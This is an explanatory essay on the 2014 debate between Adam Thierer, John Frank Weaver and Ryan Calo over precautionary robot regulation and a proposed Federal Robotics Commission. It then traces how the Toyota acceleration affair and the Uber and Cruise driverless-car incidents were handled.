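# Adam Thierer's 2014 Case Against a Federal Robotics Commission and Precautionary Regulation

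## Two proposals for governing robots, September 2014

In September 2014 John Frank Weaver, a practising lawyer, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, each urged American government to do more about robots and artificial intelligence. Weaver wanted legislation soon, while Calo wanted a small federal agency of experts. The policy analyst Adam Thierer answered both on 22 September in a long post at the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog. He argued that new technology should be allowed by default and that courts and existing law can deal with most harms. Lawyers still cite Thierer's side of the argument when they write about AI. For example, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, draws on the book on which the post was based for the claim that policy made in fear of worst cases makes innovation less likely.

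Calo was then an assistant professor at the University of Washington School of Law. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published his paper. Thierer was a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and had previously worked at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. He is now a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, according to his author page at Reason.

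### Permission and precaution

Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, reduced the main quarrel in technology policy to whether inventors should have to get approval from public officials before they develop and release something new. Permissionless innovation is a policy default under which people may try new technologies and business models without prior approval, and society deals with problems if they arise. The default does not apply when someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, so it is largely a rule about who bears the burden of proof.

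Internet engineers were using the phrase "permissionless innovation" before Thierer did. Daigle (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, explained their usage for the Internet Society. Only the operator could launch a service on the old telephone networks, under strict regulation, whereas Tim Berners-Lee wrote the software for the Web without asking any central authority. In his book, Thierer credits Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, with tracing the network's economic benefits to this freedom, and cites a May 2012 op-ed by Cerf. Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"*, reported hearsay that Cerf coined the term, with private gatekeepers in mind more than governments. In a later talk, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer said he had not been able to find the first user. Some people credit Grace Hopper, the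 computer scientist and naval officer who said it is easier to ask forgiveness than permission, but Thierer found no sign that she ever used the phrase.

The engineers had used the phrase to describe an open network. Thierer turned it into a rule for governments and argued for extending it from software to physical things such as cars and drones, so a proposal about robots was bound to interest him.

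Thierer calls the opposing view the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that society should curtail or forbid an innovation until its developers can prove that it will cause no harm to people, or to "cultural norms", laws or traditions. Few statements of the principle go that far. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions and sets out three in order of strength. Under the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The declaration does not specify who must prove what. The strong version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, drops the conditions about cost and severity and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A "super-strong"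 version forbids the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, a higher standard of proof than criminal courts apply. Thierer's definition belongs with this last version. It is also wider in scope, since Rio and Wingspread concern the environment and human health, not norms or traditions.

The difference between strong and weak versions of the precautionary principle affects how much an attack on precaution can prove. The best-known objection to the strong version, from Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that every course of action, including inaction, carries some risk, so a rule against creating risk forbids every option. But in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he called the weak versions "unobjectionable and important". History also supports them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators long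 disregarded the danger of asbestos for lack of proof that it caused lung disease, and that the proof often came too late. The strong version has defenders too, including Sachs, who argues in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) that shifting the burden of proof makes firms responsible for researching the risks of their products.

Thierer has conceded some of this. He granted in the 2017 talk that precaution comes in many forms, and in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) he accepted it as the right default for autonomous weapons. In general, he would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. According to Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, which summarises a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, some AI policymakers in the United States and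 Britain are less even-handed and present precaution as little better than luddism.

### Weaver's call for early legislation

Weaver, an attorney whose practice includes AI, made his case on 12 September in Slate's *We Need to Pass Legislation on Artificial Intelligence Early and Often* (2014). His first example was a self-driving car Google had announced, which had no steering wheel or pedals. Google maintained that an on/off button met California's requirement that a driver be able to take over, but the state's regulators disagreed and insisted on "active physical control", meaning a wheel and brakes. Weaver applauded the regulators. He was equally pleased that four states had passed laws on autonomous cars before anyone could buy one, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was drafting rules for drones while they were still fairly rare.

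Weaver argued that the machines of the Industrial Revolution made a large American middle class possible, but that spreading the gains required laws on wages, child labour, unions and workplace safety, which took a hundred years. Later changes left legislators less time, with about thirty years between factory robots and Amazon, and about twenty between the internet and AI. In his view, legislators never properly responded to factory robots or the internet, and working people suffered as a result. Since the new technology would "almost certainly" develop faster than anyone could legislate, he thought lawmakers had to act early.

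The analogy supports less than Weaver claimed. Legislators passed factory laws after factories existed, in response to injuries and working hours they could see for themselves, so those laws are a precedent for legislating generously but not obviously for legislating before harms appear. The op-ed is also vaguer than its title. Weaver drafted no statute and did not ask makers to prove their robots harmless. He noted approvingly that the new rules had less to do with permits and registration than with people's safety and privacy. But the steering-wheel rule was an ex ante rule, which cars had to satisfy before anyone tested them on the road.

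### Calo's Federal Robotics Commission

In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, Calo (2014) called for expertise rather than the statutes Weaver wanted. He opened with the Department of Transportation asking NASA to find out whether faulty software had made Toyotas accelerate by themselves, which he considered a poor long-term approach. He defined a robot as a system that senses the world, processes what it senses, and then acts on the world. A laptop with a camera does only the first two. Calo argued that three properties of such systems, taken together, pose a distinct legal problem.

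One is embodiment. Americans have tolerated a good deal of harm from the internet, especially to privacy and security, but robots are "software that can touch you", and Calo expected Americans to tolerate less once software could break bones.

Another is emergent behaviour, meaning useful behaviour that the operator could not have anticipated. Amazon bought Kiva Systems because its robots organise a warehouse in a way no human would. But blame in criminal and tort law depends largely on what someone intended or could have foreseen. Calo's example was a program by the artist Darius Kazemi that bought random things on Amazon. If it bought something illegal where Kazemi lived, many statutes would not apply to him, because he had not intended to buy it. If a machine can injure people, the result could be "victims without perpetrators". Calo thought people who escape blame may use robots too much,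 while people who fear unlimited liability may never use helpful ones.

The last is social meaning. People tend to respond to robots as if someone were there, and soldiers have reportedly even risked their lives to save a military robot. The law distinguishes persons from things, and Calo thought courts would have to revisit that distinction in areas such as punishment and damages.

Most of the paper's evidence consists of cases in which he thought officials had already stumbled:

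- **Driverless cars.** Nevada passed the first driverless car law in 2011 and defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which artificial intelligence substitutes for a human operator in any way. That took in ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance. The state had to repeal the definition and write another.
- **Drones.** The FAA at first kept its distance from privacy, on the ground that its expertise was in safety, and took the subject up only under heavy outside pressure. Drone laws meanwhile borrowed the FAA's definition of an unmanned aircraft, so they missed a camera robot that climbs the side of a building.
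- **Trading algorithms.** Four years after the "flash crash" of 2010, when the stock market lost a significant share of its value within minutes, the Securities and Exchange Commission seemed to Calo no nearer a solution. He added a hypothetical: a learning program that pieces together what amounts to inside information from innocent data, without its owner's knowledge. The rules require that a trader be aware of using such information, so a prosecution might well fail.
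- **Cognitive radio.** These radios choose their own frequency and power, which would let many more devices share the airwaves but could also drown out emergency services. A hacker might persuade one that it is in the Colorado mountains when it is in San Francisco. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had been studying them for ten years.
- **Surgical robots.** Here the complaint was haste. Some critics thought that the Food and Drug Administration had approved robotic surgery too quickly by treating it as a kind of keyhole surgery. When a robot glitches, the surgical team has to switch to manual methods and keep the patient under anaesthetic for longer.

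The cases vary in strength. Nevada's law clearly contained a drafting error that an engineer would have caught, but outside commentators did catch it and the legislature fixed it without a federal adviser. The surgical example rests on malpractice suits, and the insider-trading one is hypothetical. Cognitive radio is the most awkward example for Calo, because the FCC is a specialised technology agency with its own engineers, roughly the type he wanted more of, and it had spent a decade without settling the matter. His explanation was that the FCC lacked deep knowledge of emergent software in particular, and could use help weighing technologists' claims against those of incumbents such as the Navy.

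He proposed that the Federal Robotics Commission start small, with a handful of engineers and computer scientists working beside experts in law and policy. It would have six tasks. It would channel federal money into basic robotics research and attract technologists who might otherwise avoid government. It would advise other federal agencies, from the Department of Transportation on cars to the FCC on radios, as well as federal, state and local lawmakers. It would also convene industry, government, academics and non-governmental organisations from home and abroad, and file amicus briefs (submissions from non-parties) in lawsuits about complex software and hardware.

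None of these tasks includes the power to command anyone. Calo called the idea a thought experiment and his conclusion tentative. He wrote that a general enforcement regime would be highly undesirable so early in the technology's life, and he expressly declined to endorse a precautionary default. He saw dangers in robotics but did not think they justified a set of specific rules about robots, let alone a presumption against using them. In earlier work, he had argued that makers of open robotic platforms deserve immunity for what their users do.

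The dispute with Thierer depends on two passages in Calo's proposal that qualify the body's advisory role. In the introduction, Calo wrote that the body would not make rules about how people use robots, "at least not in any initial incarnation". Later he wrote that if robotics came to matter as much as cars or broadcasting, the country should already have the "kernel" of a body able, in time, to "coordinate and regulate the technology in earnest". Calo thus openly presented the advisory role as provisional. The second passage also gives one of his main reasons for wanting a new body instead of relying on existing ones.

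### The objections Calo expected

Reactions to the idea had varied, but its critics tended to ask whether the country needed another agency. Calo admitted that agencies can be inefficient and that the firms they oversee can capture them, but he thought these problems applied to agencies in general and had little to do with robots. Radio had led to the Federal Radio Commission and then the FCC, and trains and aircraft had led to their own agencies, so he thought it would be odd to assume that no other technology would lead to one. To those who thought it was too early to regulate, he replied that regulation and innovation are not inherently opposed. Google itself had lobbied Nevada for rules on driverless cars, presumably to remove doubt about whether they were legal.

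Calo had more trouble with a narrower objection, that existing bodies could do the commission's work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Congressional Research Service already advised government on technical questions, and the White House office had for a time employed a serious roboticist, Vijay Kumar. Calo conceded the point in theory but argued that scattered expertise would make less and less sense as robotics grew. He added that it would be uncomfortable for a body that advises on one issue, or advises only Congress, to become everyone's adviser. That is a weak reason in the near term, since a new mandate for NIST would be cheaper than a new commission. His long-term reason is stronger, but it depends on wanting a regulator eventually.

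The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow had questioned whether robots are a separate subject at all. His Guardian column of April 2014, *Why it is not possible to regulate robots*, responded to an earlier law review article by Calo. In his own notice of the column, *Why I don't believe in robots* (2014), he argued that the most important fact about a robot is the code running on it. Doctorow could think of no legal principle that would suit a robot and not be just as useful for a computer. He still suggested in the column that governments might require public review of code or a driving test for self-driving cars, that insurers might set conditions for cover, and that courts might attach liability to particular programming practices.

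Calo answered by pointing to robots' embodiment, which allows them to cause physical harm. If a word processor crashes and destroys an important document, its owner generally cannot sue the software company, partly because of the economic loss doctrine, which keeps purely financial losses out of tort law. The doctrine does not bar a suit over a glitch that injures someone. Federal law likewise protects Facebook from liability for much of what its users post, but Calo doubted that a shop selling drone apps would have the same protection if one of its apps hurt a bystander.

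These examples show that the law treats a robot's failures differently from a laptop's, but the difference depends on the kind of harm, a distinction courts made long before anyone proposed a category called robots. Two of Calo's own cases, trading algorithms and cognitive radio, involve software that has no physical contact with anyone. To include them, he had to stretch his definition to machines that act on the world "physically, or at least directly." His fallback argument was better. Even if Doctorow was right that robots are only computers, computers were growing more complex and increasingly acting on the world without a human in between, and few people in civilian government understood them.

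## Thierer's reply of 22 September 2014

Thierer (2014), in *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission*, began with two principles he wanted governments to follow as far as possible. One is to avoid precautionary regulation of new inventions and treat innovators as innocent until proven guilty, unless a thorough benefit-cost analysis documents a clear need for immediate restraints. The other is to avoid rigid rules and agencies for a single technology or sector. He preferred looser remedies such as education, social norms, self-regulation and public pressure, backed by existing tort, contract and property law.

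Weaver's call for early laws conflicts with the principle about precaution, and Calo's proposed commission conflicts with the one about single-technology agencies. The exception depends on a benefit-cost analysis, which for a surgical robot or a driverless car requires people who understand the machine. Calo complained that civilian government had very few of them.

### The case against Weaver

Thierer mainly objected that Weaver ignored the downsides of precaution. He argued that a society that bases policy on fear of the worst cases will never see the best ones, because people learn by taking risks and sometimes failing. Rules written in advance also tend to be rigid, expensive and slow to change, and the problems they address may never arise. This is a good reason to count lost opportunities before legislating, but it does not show that those losses will exceed the injuries that rules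 would prevent. Thierer gave no example of a robot law that had already left the public worse off. He also wrongly classed Weaver's proposal as precautionary in the strict sense.

Thierer then accused Weaver of contradicting himself. In Slate, Weaver had urged lawmakers to get ahead of a technology that he expected to develop faster than they could respond. Thierer replied that if it moves that fast, nobody can get ahead of it except with rules strict enough to stop it.

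The two positions are compatible, though. People who know they are slow have a reason to start early, and a legislature can require autonomous cars to carry insurance before it knows which cars will reach the market. But early legislators lack knowledge. Weaver hoped that the FAA's drafters were thinking about future drones as well as current ones, which would be difficult, since Nevada's legislators could not correctly define even the cars already on their roads. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, describes a dilemma in which acting too early may discourage discovery, but waiting may allow serious harm and create billionaires ready to capture the regulators. Thierer's point is therefore a reason to avoid detailed early rules, but waiting also has risks.

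### Regulatory creep

Thierer noted that Calo was proposing an advisory body, but thought it "a bit disingenuous" to pretend that such a body would not soon have sweeping powers. He wrote that few agencies start out purely as advisers and never go on to regulate the subject they are named for. He suspected from Calo's earlier writing that Calo was hoping for this outcome.

Thierer named no agency in the post that developed in this way. He also omitted the best evidence for his suspicion, Calo's remark about the "kernel" of a future regulator. He quoted only the milder phrase "initial incarnation" and concluded that Calo's intentions were unclear.

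Some federal bodies have remained advisers. The National Transportation Safety Board has investigated accidents since 1967 and recommends safety measures, but other agencies, such as the FAA, decide whether to adopt them. The board's role is not purely advisory, since it also hears appeals from pilots whom the FAA has penalised. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on technical questions from 1972 until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Calo mentions the closure in a footnote and says that one version of his idea would revive the office. The closure suggests a different danger, that a purely advisory body may have few defenders when Congress wants to save money.

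In both cases somebody else held and kept the power to make rules. Calo's commission would begin in the same position, since the agencies it advised would already be regulating cars, drones and medical devices. But the "kernel" passage describes a body that might eventually take over some of that work. Thierer's prediction is therefore a fairly convincing reading of Calo, though it is doubtful as a general law about agencies.

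Congress could reduce the risk by denying the commission rule-making power in its founding statute or by giving it an expiry date. A later Lawfare article recommends limiting the duration of regulation, partly to guard against creep. Thierer suggested getting the advice instead from the National Science Foundation or from a group of many experts and institutions, because "a single point of action is also a single point of failure".

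### Capture and the record of existing agencies

Calo had conceded the risk of regulatory capture in one sentence, but Thierer thought it deserved far more attention. He quoted the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued in *The Economics of Regulation* (1971) that a commission responsible for an industry's performance is always under pressure to protect the companies in it, because it relies on those companies to deliver the service.

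One of Thierer's two main cases was the FCC, about which he and Brent Skorup had published a 66-page law review article in 2013. Many of the FCC's early supporters had expected the kind of expert, independent agency that Calo had in mind. Instead, Thierer wrote, broadcasters spent almost eight decades using regulation to fend off new competitors. Reason's *Regulatory Robophobia*, which a Mercatus colleague of Thierer's wrote in early 2015, gives the example of cable television, which the FCC moved quickly to suppress when it appeared in the 1960s, to the benefit of established broadcasters.

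His other example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares and helped the airlines run what amounted to a cartel after the Second World War. President Carter appointed Kahn to reform it in the 1970s. Kahn decided that the only way to help consumers was to abolish the board, and Democrats in Congress and the administration worked with him to do so.

These are strong cases, but they involve agencies that control who can operate in a market. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided who could fly where and at what price, and the FCC grants broadcasting licences. Such decisions can be worth fortunes to established firms, and Kahn was describing commissions with powers of this sort. Robot makers would gain less from capturing a body that only gives advice, although it would still influence research funding and other agencies. The Civil Aeronautics Board's own chairman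 dismantled it, which also weakens the view that capture is inescapable.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), argue that writers often diagnose capture on thin evidence. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, in which special interests distort regulation that still does more good than harm. Thierer's case against creating any new agency depends on strong capture being common, which two examples cannot show.

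Still, safety agencies can also be captured by the industries they regulate. *Regulatory Robophobia* quotes Jim Williams, the head of the FAA's drone office, on complaints from people in the aerial photography business that unapproved drone operators were taking their customers. "We will investigate those," he said. Thierer demanded that anyone who proposes an agency specify safeguards against capture, and Calo had specified none.

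Thierer also wanted Congress to reform or close failing agencies before it added another. Calo had cited earlier technology agencies as precedents without asking whether they had done a good job, and Thierer wanted proof that expert bureaucracies are worth their cost compared with the alternatives. That request is reasonable, but Thierer's own examples were both economic regulators. He left out the safety record of agencies that oversee dangerous machines, which is a closer comparison for robots. Closing an obsolete agency also would not give the FAA the expertise to evaluate a pilotless aircraft.

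Frank Tobe, the publisher of The Robot Report, made a better version of this objection from within robotics. He complained in Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) that Calo had left out the National Robotics Initiative, two congressional caucuses and the White House's efforts at coordination. Tobe thought that acting without these groups would waste an opportunity, since they were already making slow progress on government planning and funding.

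### Steam, computing and the Internet

Thierer considered his argument about American leadership the most important. Calo had warned that countries with a better "legal and policy infrastructure" for robotics would overtake the United States. Thierer asked whether America had needed a Federal Steam Agency, a Federal Computer Commission or a Federal Internet Commission to get ahead in those fields.

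With the Internet, he wrote, the government had deliberately done the opposite. He credited Democrats, above all Ira Magaziner, who worked on the Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. In it the administration recommended that the private sector lead and that governments avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce and encourage self-regulation where possible, even when some collective action is necessary. Thierer thought the administration's earlier decision to open the Internet fully to commerce had mattered even more.

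Steam is a poor example for Thierer. Boilers exploded, often on crowded river steamboats, and Congress passed safety laws in 1838 and 1852. The 1852 law created a corps of federal inspectors, which was something like a Federal Steam Agency. It came decades after the first steamboats and in response to deaths, which is the order Thierer recommends. But Congress acted because of bodily injury, which was also Calo's reason for thinking that robots would need different treatment from the Internet.

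The Internet itself began with public money. The Defense Department paid for ARPANET, the research network that it grew from, and the National Science Foundation later funded a network linking universities. Thierer had dismissed this argument in 2009, in a hostile review of a book by the antitrust lawyer Gary Reback. He wrote that the Internet had been stuck in "the digital dark ages" until the government allowed commerce on it in 1992. *Regulatory Robophobia* supports him by citing a 1982 handbook in which MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory warned users that sending email over ARPANET for profit was antisocial and illegal.

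Both accounts are partly right about the history. Public money built the network, and business grew on it once the government lifted one of its own restrictions. The public funding supports the case for one task on Calo's list that Thierer did not discuss, channelling federal money into basic robotics research. But it does not show that a new commission should hand out the money, since the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation funded the network without one.

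Regulation may also have helped. Bradford (2024) writes in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that many people credit the regulation of the telephone monopoly AT&T, and its break-up in 1984, with encouraging innovation on the Internet. Thierer was sceptical of such claims. His 2009 review cites the economist Robert Crandall, who surveyed 95 major monopolisation cases and found "remarkably little evidence" that the cases had improved competition.

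Calo agreed with Thierer about much of this history. He thought early decisions to apply the First Amendment online and to protect platforms from liability for their users' posts had allowed the Internet to thrive. But he did not think government could be as "hands off" with machines that act on the physical world. The 1997 Framework is about commerce and offers little guidance on how well a robot's brakes should work. Aircraft and medical devices are closer comparisons, and American firms became leaders in both under federal safety regulation.

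### Robots and computers

Thierer also predicted that a Federal Robotics Commission would become "a de facto Federal Computing Commission", because driverless cars and drones depend on the same microprocessors, sensors and wireless networks as everything else. He sided with Doctorow and found Calo's answer about embodiment unconvincing. He argued that a physical body does not make a robot's effect on society more profound than a computer's, since people also fear cyberattacks that could bring down whole economies.

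He added that he did not necessarily share those fears, which weakens the comparison. The comparison also misses Calo's point that courts treat a broken bone differently from a lost document, whichever technology matters more to society. The objection about scope is more serious. Tobe observed that analysts presenting their work on civilian robotics could not agree on what a robot was, and that nobody can regulate something they have not defined. A regulator needs a clearer definition than an adviser does, so this objection gets stronger if the commission's powers grow.

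### Whether regulation slows innovation

Thierer's post rests on the broader claim that precautionary policy "typically results in technological stasis". Much of the evidence since then concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Some of it supports Thierer. *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, reports that venture capital investment in European technology firms has fallen 26 percent relative to the United States since the law. Silicon Continent reports a similar fall in the number of deals and says that new entries in Google's app store halved.

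Bradford accepts that the GDPR has been costly, especially for small firms, but points out that some of the missing apps may have been mere copies. She argues that the law does not explain why the biggest technology companies are American. She attributes the gap mainly to Europe's fragmented market, thin capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract foreign talent. This answers people who blame Europe's weakness on regulation alone, but it leaves open how much more Europe might have produced with lighter rules.

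Bradford also argues that regulation can stimulate invention. She draws on the economist Michael Porter, who proposed that strict rules can push firms to redesign their products in ways that more than repay the cost of compliance. One of her examples is Apple, whose advertising revenue soared after it began asking iPhone users in 2021 whether apps could track them. This is not a very good example, because Bradford herself calls Apple's privacy practices a business strategy and not only a response to European law, and part of the gain came at Meta's expense.

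In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a review of this literature for Brookings, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) found that regulation does not consistently suppress or promote innovation. One study of 61 countries found that firms heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8% of their profits after the GDPR. Small technology firms fared worse, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. Innovation is hard to measure, because research budgets can include compliance costs and patenting varies by industry.

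The review found stronger evidence that uncertainty about the rules does harm. Firms put off investments they cannot reverse when they do not know which rules will apply. The maker of the first medical device in a new category spends about a third longer in the American approval process than later entrants do, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance. Meyers and de Streel (2026) likewise conclude that the effect of regulation depends on how the rules are designed. Their paper, *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, is from a Brussels think tank with support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. They warn that overly prescriptive regulation can lock in existing technology, but credit Europe's mandatory GSM standard for mobile phones with helping Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders.

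So Thierer's claim about stasis is too strong, although the costs to small firms are real. The GDPR is a privacy law, and its effects are weak evidence of what an advisory commission would do. The finding about uncertainty is a problem for everyone in the dispute, because uncertainty can come from a hasty law that has to be rewritten, like Nevada's, or from waiting years for courts to decide who pays when a robot hurts someone, which was one of Calo's worries.

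### The alternative and a concession

Thierer wanted Congress to face hard questions itself instead of passing them to agencies. "Either you believe in democracy or you don't," he wrote. This is a better argument against Calo than against Weaver, who had asked elected legislators to write the laws.

For accidents, Thierer relied on the common law, which judges develop case by case, and especially on product liability. Product liability law already lets injured people seek compensation on several grounds, including negligence, design defects, failure to warn and breach of warranty. Thierer cited an April 2014 Brookings paper by John Villasenor, who argued that courts had generally handled new technologies well and would adapt to autonomous vehicles too. Thierer advised policymakers to be patient while people learn to cope and "muddle through".

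The law professor Anupam Chander quotes Jonathan Zittrain on the assumption behind this kind of patience, that someone can solve most problems later. This assumption often holds for minor damage, such as a dented car, but less often for a death. Some scholars also doubt that the old doctrines can be extended far enough. In *The Future is Almost Here*, published by the Virginia Law Review, two of them defend their view that automated vehicles need a new legal regime.

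Thierer allowed for some regulation. He wrote that remedies after the fact should "generally" take priority over controls in advance, and that robotics and AI may even require "a little preemptive, precautionary policy". His only tests for recognising such cases were benefit-cost analysis and trying everything else first. The concession brings him closer to Calo than his tone suggests, since Calo also opposed a general enforcement regime and a precautionary default. They still disagreed about whether government needs a dedicated staff to identify the cases that need rules.

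### Reception

Robohub, a robotics news site, ran the opening of Thierer's post the next day. A day later it published the essay *A call for debate on robot policy* (2014) by Andra Keay, managing director of Silicon Valley Robotics. Keay supported a US robotics commission while the field was young, but thought a single central agency would not be enough for a technology with uses almost everywhere.

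The libertarian magazine Reason sided with Thierer in two articles. *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* predicted that the commissioners would try to expand their budgets and power, and that the commission would do for robots what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done for nuclear power. But that agency had licensing powers from the start, so its history is not evidence that advisers turn into regulators. *Regulatory Robophobia* mostly repeated Thierer's case. It added that railway companies had captured the Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887, long before the creation of the railway agency Calo had cited as a precedent. It also defined permissionless innovation as "totally unfettered freedom" to experiment, which left out Thierer's exceptions.

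Calo restated his case in Scientific American in November 2014, as Gallagher Law Library's *A Federal Robotics Commission?* (2014) records, and in the New York Times the following January. In the Times piece, *A new regulatory agency for autonomous technology is needed first* (2015), which Robohub excerpted, Calo worried that state and local governments would have to take Google's word for the safety of its cars or else block them entirely. Officials who cannot check a company's claims depend on the company, so this partly answers the objection about regulatory capture, although Calo did not present it that way. The piece also suggests that ignorance can make an agency more restrictive. Calo thought the FAA was unlikely to allow deliveries by pilotless drones because it could not evaluate their safety systems.

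By 2016 Calo was talking about AI as well as robots. Stanford CIS's *Robotics experts tell Congress the U.S. is in danger* quotes him as saying that it was "premature to write rules" for either, but that the federal government needed dedicated experts who could ask the right questions when "asked to sign off on new technologies". According to the reporter, the commission Calo had in mind could "review computational systems" to make sure they complied with the law. If that paraphrase is accurate, Calo's proposal had moved towards the body Thierer predicted, one that checks products and covers computing in general.

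## Driverless cars and drones without a robotics commission, 2014 to 2026

Congress never created the commission Calo proposed. Courts and existing agencies dealt with driverless cars and drones instead. This is roughly what Thierer wanted, although the agencies relied more on permits and advance rules than he recommended.

### Toyota's throttle

Calo opened his paper with the Toyota affair, which had tested agencies and courts before he or Thierer wrote. In 2002 Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Some Toyota drivers reported that their cars sped up by themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, blamed floor mats that trapped the pedal and, later, pedals that stuck.

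In September 2007 NHTSA told Toyota that a recall was necessary, and Toyota recalled 55,000 floor mats. It recalled 3.8 million vehicles only after a fatal crash in August 2009. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, Toyota eventually recalled nearly eight million and paid $48.8 million in penalties. Members of Congress still suspected the software, so in March 2010 NHTSA brought in NASA.

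NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry. The engineers had unrestricted access to the design and examined more than 280,000 lines of code. They also tested six cars whose owners had complained and exposed them to strong electromagnetic interference. They identified two ways the electronics could, in theory, make a car accelerate without recording a fault. Two precise electrical failures might occur together in the pedal sensors, or the main processor's software might malfunction without the monitoring system detecting it. They found no evidence that either had happened to a customer. They concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of large throttle openings, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

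Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, left out that qualification. "The verdict is in," he said. "There is no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Calo quoted him and wrote that NASA had been able to clear Toyota's software.

He did not mention that an Oklahoma jury had found against Toyota eleven months earlier, in a case about a car of the same model year. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied the source code, testified that several faults in the throttle software could have caused the crash. Toyota had won three earlier jury trials, but the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013) reported that none of them had involved the defect Barr described. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation.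 Insurance Journal's *Toyota Settles Acceleration Case After $3 Million Verdict* (2013) reported that Toyota settled on confidential terms before jurors could decide on punitive damages.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. NASA looked for proof that a fault had caused the accelerations drivers reported, whereas a civil jury decides what more probably than not caused one crash. Because the case was settled, no appeal court reviewed Barr's evidence.

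Thierer could fairly cite Bookout in support of his case. The plaintiffs' lawyers found an expert the regulator lacked, and the jury applied ordinary product liability law. But the verdict came six years after the crash, and a jury cannot order a recall. Barr told the Los Angeles Times afterwards that Toyotas with software-controlled throttles "remain a danger to the public", and if he was right, compensating two families did little to protect other drivers.

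The case also supports Calo's complaint about expertise, whether or not Barr was right about the software. If he was right, some of NASA's best engineers had missed a dangerous defect during ten months on loan. If he was wrong, the jury needed neutral technical advice, and Calo had proposed that his commission file briefs in such cases, among other tasks.

A new commission was not necessarily the best remedy. In 2012 a committee of experts reviewed the affair in the National Research Council's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*. It found that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation, but called it "troubling" that the agency could not convincingly answer questions about electronics by itself, especially since throttle controls were simple compared with the systems to come. Yet the committee thought it unrealistic for NHTSA to hire every specialist it might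 need, according to Claims Journal's *Electronics in Autos Pose New Safety Issues* (2012). It wanted the agency to know enough to judge when to ask for help. The same year, Congress passed a law creating a council on vehicle electronics, software and emerging technologies inside NHTSA, partly to pool expertise across the agency. Calo's paper does not mention the council, which was a cheaper version of his idea, limited to one industry.

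### Driverless cars

Thierer relied on John Villasenor for the claim that courts would cope with driverless cars. Villasenor argued in Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* that judges decide novel cases, legal scholars distil the decisions into general principles, and later courts apply them. Manufacturers who expect to pay for defects have a strong reason to prevent them. In one of his examples, a company tests automatic brakes only on dry roads. Someone hurt on a rainy day could sue for negligence, because any carmaker should foresee rain.

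Thierer quoted this part of the argument but not Villasenor's view that driverless cars would need national safety standards in the long term. Villasenor did not want the industry to wait for these standards, but he saw a "clear role" for the federal government in setting them, so he expected courts and regulators to share the work.

Arizona soon provided a test of permissive policy. Uber moved its experimental cars there in December 2016, after California insisted on a permit. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian, because the designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The backup driver was looking at a phone. The board mainly blamed the driver's inattention,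 but also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no court ruled on the software. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Calo had feared "victims without perpetrators". Herzberg's death did have a perpetrator in law, but it was an employee who had not designed the system. Any engineer could have foreseen that people jaywalk, so the failure was not emergent behaviour of the kind Calo described.

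In October 2023, a car with a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The permit system let the state take the cars off the road within weeks, while a lawsuit would have taken years to do so, if it did at all.

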